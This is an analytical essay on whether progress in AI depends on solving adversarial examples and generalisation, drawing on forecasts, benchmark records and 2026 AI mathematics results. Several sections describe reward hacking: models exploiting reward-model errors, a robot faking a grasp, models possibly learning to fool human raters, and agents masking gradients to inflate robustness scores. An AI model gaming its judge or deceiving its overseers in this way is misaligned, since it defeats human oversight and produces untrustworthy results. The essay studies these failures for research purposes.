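Even if the current recipe falls short, any better one may combine familiar parts. Amodei thinks the gap in sample efficiency is a "genuine puzzle" that probably doesn't matter, because broader training has closed similar gaps before. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and improvements on that text carried over poorly to other kinds of text. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a wide sample of the internet, and it began to generalise. Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Companies began with mathematics competitions and are now adding many other tasks.

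Patel asked why companies build practice tasks for particular programs, such as Slack, if models will soon learn such things for themselves. Amodei replied that Anthropic wants breadth so that the model will generalise, and does not plan to cover every skill. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, found this unconvincing because he had seen no compelling evidence of broad transfer after more than a year of such training. He also cited a supplier of practice tasks who said that each one takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single observed failure. The later jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores does not settle the dispute, since developers could have trained their models on similar games.

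Computation can also substitute for data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel describes EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games by simulating dozens of steps for every step it takes in the real game. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had played for just as long. Its designers used known techniques, so human-level efficiency in this narrow setting did not require a new principle of learning. Simulating a courtroom or a company is much harder than simulating an Atari game, and Patel calls extending the approach to language models speculative.

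He describes another candidate, on-policy self-distillation, which also refines existing methods. A model works on a real task for a long session and learns from what happens. The developer then trains a fresh copy, which has not seen the session, to match the experienced model's predictions. This moves lessons from the session into the weights without anyone grading the result.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) lists four possible routes to human-level sample efficiency: better training algorithms, better learning within a session, synthetic data, and an entirely new paradigm. Only the new paradigm clearly requires the kind of missing principle Sutskever has in mind. The weakest part of the argument is therefore the inference that a principle is missing because scale has not worked.

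### The version for adversarial examples

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a standard adversarial example, a picture of a cat that a network labels "guacamole". He says that nobody will ever attack anyone this way, but that the failure points to "something fundamental" about all machine learning models.

*Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (Olsson, 2019) states this distinction most clearly. A real-world threat model specifies who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. A thief can avoid being recognised by a camera by wearing a mask, so a defence against invisible pixel changes gives little protection. An unsolved research problem can still be worth studying if nobody knows how to solve even a simplified case. Olsson observed that machine learning experts usually understand the difference, but journalists and policymakers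 often miss it.

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. In both cases, a system must behave well on exponentially many possible inputs, of which people can check only a few. Image classification is the easier case because people mostly agree about what a photograph shows. The group therefore warns that alignment may be harder than adversarial examples, which remain unsolved after more than a decade of work. They hope that ideas for solving adversarial examples "may then transfer" to alignment, but have no result showing this. Solving an easier problem also may not help with a harder one. Longer reasoning, for example, has helped language models resist some attacks on explicit rules but has done little for altered images.

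A more direct connection runs through the way companies train their models. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets it out. Many training methods use one network to judge another. A developer collects people's ratings of answers, trains a reward model to predict those ratings, and then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Write the reward model's score for an answer $a$ as

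$$\hat r(a) = r(a) + e(a),$$

where $r(a)$ is the score a careful person would give and $e(a)$ is the reward model's error. Training the main model to raise $\hat r$ rewards it equally for better answers and for answers that exploit the error.

Suppose true scores run from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in a million, which is gibberish that it scores at 100. A test on 10,000 random answers has only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. But a search through ten million answers would find about ten of these gibberish answers and rank them above every good one. Training therefore makes the main model act like an attacker searching for inputs that fool a classifier, even if the main model doesn't intend any deception.

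FAR.AI's Go adversary started from random weights and decisively beat KataGo after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, so an attacker can be much less sophisticated than its target. FAR.AI also notes that reward models for text give high scores to gibberish, even when researchers keep retraining them while the main model trains against them. Developers respond by penalising the main model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits the damage but also limits how much the model can improve.

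The danger depends on how developers use the judge. FAR.AI rates it as high when the main model's training depends directly on the judge's score. It is lower when the main model learns by imitating examples, or when the judge only inspects the finished model. But if a model fails inspection, a company that has spent a lot of money on it will probably adjust it and inspect it again, which gives the model more chances to pass by accident.

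One reply is that a judge only has to be right about the answers the main model produces during training, not about every possible answer. People can spot gibberish and correct the judge. FAR.AI accepts that this helps, but warns that the main model may find new faults faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people. In one case, a robot learned to look as if it were grasping an object without doing so. FAR.AI also thinks robustness may be too hard to achieve, and prefers research on training methods that still work when the judge has faults. If that research succeeds, alignment will not require solving adversarial examples first.

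Sutskever suggested that the fragile way models learn human values may be a case of unreliable generalisation.

### How a solution could speed up AI

A new principle would matter most if it worked for many tasks. Forethought points out that learning algorithms tend to transfer even when trained networks do not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The transformer was first used for text and now works for images, sound and robot control. These examples are favourable, because people remember the algorithms that spread, but they still support the idea that a better way of learning would help with problems other than the one that inspired it.

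The most obvious benefit would be **less data for each skill**. According to Patel, teaching a model a new skill currently requires hundreds of experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes, in an industry that earns billions of dollars a year. Companies can afford this for common office tasks because they pay once and use the result in billions of sessions.

Sample efficiency matters more where practice is scarce. A developer can let a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming task, but cannot send a thousand agents through the checkout of a real online shop without being blocked. Patel thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though success is easy to check in both. He acknowledges other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual data. Court cases and elections offer even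 less practice, because each takes months and nobody can replay it.

A more efficient method would also help models learn on the job. They already learn well from material in their input, but keeping it there takes a lot of memory. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token adds 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens take 320 gigabytes. Updating the weights would store what they learn compactly, but this takes far more examples than one user supplies. The coding tool Cursor updates a model's weights using over 400 million requests a day, all directed at a single objective.

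Reed objects that no gain in learning efficiency can help where the relevant data do not exist. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine. Forethought replies that people could quickly collect data for most jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. That seems right for jobs that many people already do, but it does not answer Reed's objection for decisions that nobody has yet made and tested.

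Better generalisation might also make models **more reliable on long tasks**. If a model completes each step with probability $p$ and can't repair its mistakes, it completes all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% then raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Models can repair some of their mistakes, so the formula exaggerates the difficulty, but a small gain per step can still make a large difference.

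The evidence that poor generalisation limits how well models do on long tasks is weak. Amodei told Patel that a model may do worse on long inputs if its developer trained it on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks does not generalise well to long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into it. Amodei's remark was about the length of the input, which is different from the number of decisions in a task. It also doesn't show how much longer models could work without failing if they generalised better.

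Finally, a solution could provide **reward models that withstand optimisation**. If reward models were hard to fool, developers might be able to train AI on essays, research plans and business decisions as heavily as they now do on mathematics. Current automatic graders fall well short of this even for programming. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader accepted.

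There is good evidence that models exploit weak judges, but the claim that robust judges would speed up progress is only an inference, because nobody has yet built one and measured the gain. A perfect judge may also be impossible. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model always departs somewhat from its intended objective, because its design, its data and the optimisation process each introduce errors. A useful judge's errors would have to be too small or too hard to find to be worth exploiting.

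### Links to AI timelines

Few people seem to have explicitly tied a solution to AI timelines. Most of those who have were discussing generalisation, and they disagree about whether a solution or advanced AI would come first. Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think and learn as competently as a person, depends entirely on solving six problems. These include data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The essay claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to reconcile with models that learn new games more efficiently than people do.

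In Forethought's scenario, the order is reversed: AI takes over AI research while still learning less efficiently than people, and only then discovers a much more efficient learning algorithm. Within about a year, it can do most of the work in competitive industries. Inefficient learning slows the early part, because the AIs would understand their own new techniques poorly without the millions of human-written explanations that exist for old ones. On this view, solving these problems would speed up progress that was already very fast.

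In 2023, FAR.AI roughly estimated a 20% chance that the problem of adversarial examples would be solved before transformative AI (AI that reshapes the economy and society), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These odds imply that transformative AI would most likely arrive with the problem still unsolved. FAR.AI also found it plausible, though it was deeply uncertain, that systems so easy to exploit offer only a "facsimile" of intelligence, in which case transformative AI would probably be decades away.

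### Why a solution might mean less than it seems

A narrow fix can beat a benchmark. For example, rounding every pixel to black or white perfectly protects black and white images from small perturbations, but it involves no understanding of what the images show. Someone might find a less obvious trick of this kind for photographs with perturbations of up to 8/255.

The two problems may also have separate solutions, since a classifier can be right about every natural photograph and still fail on altered ones. But KataGo's failure to recognise new versions of the ring attack involved both problems, and extra synthetic images have improved clean and robust accuracy together. Carlini (2022) also hints at a connection by asking in his slides whether six years of training robust networks would beat a single diffusion model, an image generator. If a generator built to model ordinary images can rival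 specialised defences, learning more about the data may help with both problems.

Carlini also compares the field with cryptography, where a standard cipher became "basically perfect" within about six years, whereas researchers working on adversarial examples were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. FAR.AI uses the same history more hopefully. A cipher adopted in the 1970s was broken in 1999, but its replacement, adopted in 2001, remains secure in practice, so a long run of failures can end in a lasting solution. But a better cipher did not make computers more intelligent, and a robust classifier might be just as specialised an achievement. Cryptographers also had an easier target, because they could design the function they wanted to protect, while a classifier has to match human judgements that nobody can write down.

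A theory of generalisation might fully explain why neural networks generalise without helping anyone build better ones. The mathematics of double descent clarified why very large models need not overfit, but engineers were already building such models. Theory has led to some practical gains, such as the rule for reusing learning rates on larger models, so a theory of generalisation could also turn out to be useful.

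### What would count as a solution?

Whether solving these problems would be a sign of fundamental progress depends on what "solved" means. FAR.AI would call adversarial robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It would tolerate an attacker who could always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade, or who could briefly divert most of the system's resources without lasting harm. This is a sensible standard for safety, but fundamental progress requires a different one, because a company might meet FAR.AI's standard with access controls and human checks, without learning anything new about neural networks.

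| Result | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| A CIFAR-10 network reaches 95% robust accuracy within 8/255 but fails when the picture is slightly rotated | No, because the defence covers only the changes used in the test |
| A classifier resists many kinds of attack that its designers never specified, keeps its ordinary accuracy, and survives years of adaptive attacks | Yes, for adversarial examples |
| A bound calculated after training comes close to a network's test error | No, because a test set already provides the figure |
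| A theory predicts how far many different networks will fall on a new kind of data, before anyone tests them | Yes, as an explanation of generalisation |
| A model masters a new puzzle format after training on thousands of similar puzzles | No, because it may have learned only the format |
| One training method lets a model learn several unrelated, newly invented skills from about as many examples as people need | Yes, for sample efficiency |

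Even a method that solved one of these problems might not reflect a general principle. Researchers could test this by applying the same method elsewhere. If a change to training made image classifiers robust to unfamiliar attacks, they could use it to train a reward model and check whether its scores still matched human judgement after heavy optimisation. They could also measure whether a language model trained with it needed fewer examples to learn a new skill. Success on all of these would be strong evidence that researchers had found a missing principle of learning. If the method worked only on photographs, it would solve a famous problem in computer vision but leave unexplained why people can learn from so little.

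## Has rapid AI progress needed a solution to either problem?

If AI could not advance much further without solving these problems, progress should have slowed while they remained unsolved. A forecasting contest that began in 2021 provides an early test of this, because it tracked both general ability and robustness over the same years.

### The forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two were a video-recognition test and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

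| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only score that fell short of its forecast, and its record had not risen since 2021. It was still within the range the forecasters had thought plausible, whereas the results on MATH and MMLU were far above the ranges forecast for them.

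One year of results can be misleading, though. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a model announced on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so if Minerva had been announced a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic about mathematics as well.

Later results removed that doubt. In 2021 the forecasters expected scores on MATH of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. By June 2023 the best model had reached 69.6%, already above the forecast for 2025. On MMLU, the median forecast made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

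Robust accuracy rose much more slowly. No network reached the level forecast for June 2022 until 2023, when one scored 70.69%, according to Talluri. The record rose to 73.71% in 2024, and Bunzel's July 2026 catalogue of robust models contains no CIFAR-10 network newer than that year. The best ordinary model was already 99.37% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs in 2019.

Companies also invested far more in language models than in robustness. The 2024 robustness record took somewhat more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, while outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around $2\times10^{25}$, thousands of times as many. Comparing the two therefore cannot show that robustness would have improved this slowly with equal investment. The ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted for adversarial training is better evidence on that point.

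Some forecasters soon adjusted to the faster pace. Steinhardt's predictions for June 2023, made a year ahead, were close on both MATH and MMLU. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, forecast scores for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research where human experts score 1, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The respondents' written reasons included existing trends, the strengths of reasoning models and companies' efforts to do well on particular tests, none of which requires a new principle of learning.

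Other groups were less accurate. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, in 2022 experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance, and forecasters with strong records on other subjects 2.3%. By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* found that the published predictions it checked for 2025 mostly overestimated AI, perhaps because people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from it.

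Forecasters may have been too hopeful about robustness a second time. The question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019), on the forecasting site Metaculus, concerns attackers who are not limited to small changes. In August 2025, forecasters estimated that this would happen in October 2026. That now looks too early, because leading commercial models still failed in 2026 against the faint changes that Nie and colleagues made.

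### What AI achieved with both problems open

By late 2026, the best AI systems were solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In September, another internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, and that OpenAI denied rumours about the proof's origins.

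The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely related to the prime numbers, took a little longer to prove. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt that had failed by August but still raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In November, mathematicians had a full proof, found with AI.

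Benchmark scores rose just as quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

Mathematics suits unreliable systems, because a failed attempt costs little. A model can try many approaches, and people or proof-checking software can discard the ones that don't work. Suppose each independent attempt has a 2% chance of producing a valid proof. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is

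$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%.$$

Repeated attempts help an attacker for the same reason they help a system searching for a proof: only one has to succeed. If a model withstands 98% of independent attacks, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is also about 98%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a system can prove famous theorems and still be easy to fool.

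In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work.

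These figures depend on which tasks the researchers hand over. As they come to trust the agents, they may delegate harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks suit the agents, which would exaggerate it. Still, better choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a doubling in seven months.

This record shows that AI could advance very fast without a solution to either problem. The evidence is clearest for adversarial examples. Between June 2022 and April 2026, the top score on RobustBench's list rose from 66.6% to 73.7%, removing only about a fifth of the failures, while AI's mathematical ability went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis. That kind of ability therefore does not require worst-case robustness to tiny changes.

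The answer is less clear for generalisation, because models did get better at it. The strongest ones now adapt published methods to new physics problems and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, as earlier sections described. Some of the progress may therefore have come from better generalisation. But researchers still had no theory that explains or predicts generalisation, and no training method that lets models learn from as little data as a person does.

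### Would a solution have made progress faster?

Nobody can rerun the years since 2021 with one of these problems solved, so the record doesn't reveal how much faster AI might have advanced. A simple formula shows what one would need to know. Let $s$ be the share of development time that goes on making up for poor generalisation, for example by writing separate training tasks for each skill. If a solution removed that work and changed nothing else, development would speed up by a factor of

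$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Development would be 1.25 times as fast with $s = 20\%$ and five times as fast with $s = 80\%$. Both values of $s$ are compatible with the rapid progress of the past few years. The formula also leaves out anything new that a solution would make possible.

OpenAI could estimate part of $s$ by examining the 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents did not finish unaided. Some failures presumably come from missing information or awkward software, which better generalisation would not fix. Others may happen because the tasks differ too much from the training data. If most of the failures were of the second kind, and training on a few similar tasks removed them, a more general learner would probably save a great deal of work.

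### Sutskever's forecast after a year

Sutskever's comparison of models with people was part of a broader forecast that progress would again depend on new ideas. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling, he said, because more data and computation reliably gave better results, which made it a low-risk investment. But training data are finite, and he did not believe that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed".

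He also argued that researchers could test such ideas without the largest computers. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He thought scaling had left the industry with more companies than ideas.

AI had not stalled a year later, but Sutskever had not forecast that it would. His actual forecast is harder to judge, because no company is known to have taken its 2025 methods and simply made everything 100 times larger. He had noted that companies were already moving from training on text to reinforcement learning, which he hesitated to call scaling. Some gains in 2026 came from neither larger models nor a new principle of learning. For example, GPT-5.6 tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score through better memory alone.

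Sutskever's second reason for doubt was that the economic effect of models lagged far behind their test scores. He suspected that teams inadvertently designed training tasks around the benchmarks, and that the resulting skills did not carry over to ordinary work. Revenue gives a rough check on this. Epoch AI reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, while the median forecaster in its survey had expected $16 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but probably not most of it. The forecasters expected rapid progress and predicted most of the benchmark scores well, so customers seem to have found the models more useful than the forecasters had expected from those scores. But a product can earn a lot of money and still make the strange mistakes that Sutskever described.

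### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result, and its performance on open-ended ones. They also think that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

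Narayanan had earlier described what would change his mind. In a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argued that AI often has to learn from real tasks in real organisations, which limits how fast it can advance. When Cotra asked what would happen if skills learned from games, code and simulations transferred to messier work, he agreed that significant transfer would count against his view. So would an agent that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He had seen no sign that more computation alone would make agents reliable enough.

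Cotra pointed out that transfer is hard to measure because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. The ARC-AGI-3 results have this problem, and they also come from games with fixed rules, which are very different from a task like planning a wedding.

Narayanan added a distinction that has held up well, between tasks where errors do little harm and tasks where they do serious harm. A poor paragraph in a research report wastes a reader's time, while a mistaken purchase costs money. This distinction can matter even when a computer can check the result. Whether a task is checkable is also not the only thing that determines how well AI does it. In OpenAI's figures, agents did much worse at code for serving models, which engineers can test, than at monitoring training runs, which seems to call for more judgement.

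Cotra also asked whether Narayanan would reconsider if AI companies' internal records showed that staff deferred to AI across broad areas of work, and that systems had reached the level of a team leader and handled large sums of money. He said that would be "really strong evidence". OpenAI's report is a limited version of such a record. The agents it describes finish just under half of their two-to-four-hour assignments, which is substantial work but far from leading a team.

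### Can more training tasks replace better generalisation?

Many companies are betting that training on more kinds of task will make up for weak generalisation. In November 2025, Patel suggested to Sutskever that a developer could either keep adding training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, or find a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at others.

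A rough calculation suggests that the first option could be affordable on a large scale. Suppose, for illustration, that office work contains 100,000 kinds of task that a computer can score. Reed's supplier said that an engineer needs about a week to build each practice task. Building one for each kind would take around 2,000 engineer-years, or $1 billion if each engineer costs $500,000 a year. That is about a thirtieth of the three companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2025. If training on one task also improved performance on nine others, the cost would fall to $100 million. On these figures, better generalisation would save money, but the companies could afford the work without it.

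The calculation allows only one practice task for each kind of work, and leaves out the computation needed for training. It also doesn't apply to work that no computer can score or that nobody thought to include. Cotra worries that companies might still succeed with this approach, using simulations and their own internal work to build a system that learns new tasks from few examples and is as robust as a person. Earlier products would have given the outside world little warning.

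Adding tasks to the training is less promising as a substitute for robustness, because an attacker can deliberately choose something that the training left out, while a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet isn't trying to make the model fail. New attackers beat each retrained version of KataGo this way.

### Could AI solve these problems itself?

AI systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis and do a growing share of AI research might also solve the problems that human researchers have not. So far, no public AI result on either problem seems to compare with those in pure mathematics. The closest for generalisation is the alignment training that Chen and colleagues' agents devised. For robustness, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoAdvExBench* that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real published defences and 87% of simplified ones written as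 exercises. Those agents used models that are now well out of date.

One reason may be that progress on these problems is harder to score. Suppose a company rewarded agents for raising a network's accuracy under AutoAttack. The quickest way to a high score might be to mask the gradients, which would produce defences that fail against the next adaptive attack. The company could add other agents that search for new attacks, but a defence that survived would only have withstood the attacks those agents tried.

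Certified defences are a better target, because an agent can't raise a certified score by weakening the attack. It could still exploit a bug in the checking software, but that is a smaller and more familiar problem. Certified results at the standard budget are also still weak, so they have plenty of room to improve.

In learning theory, a computer can check whether a theorem about neural networks is true, but not whether its assumptions fit the networks and data that people use. For example, one theorem correctly shows that adversarial examples are inevitable for evenly spread images, but it gives no useful guarantee for photographs. An AI system could prove thousands of such results without explaining why an ordinary image classifier generalises.

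Experiments could provide the missing check. Researchers could train several hundred networks, test them on new kinds of data and keep the results secret. AI agents would receive the training data, the training recipes and the new inputs, and would propose a formula that predicts each network's accuracy without running it. A formula that worked on networks and data unlike those used to develop it would be a real advance, even if people still had to work out why it worked.
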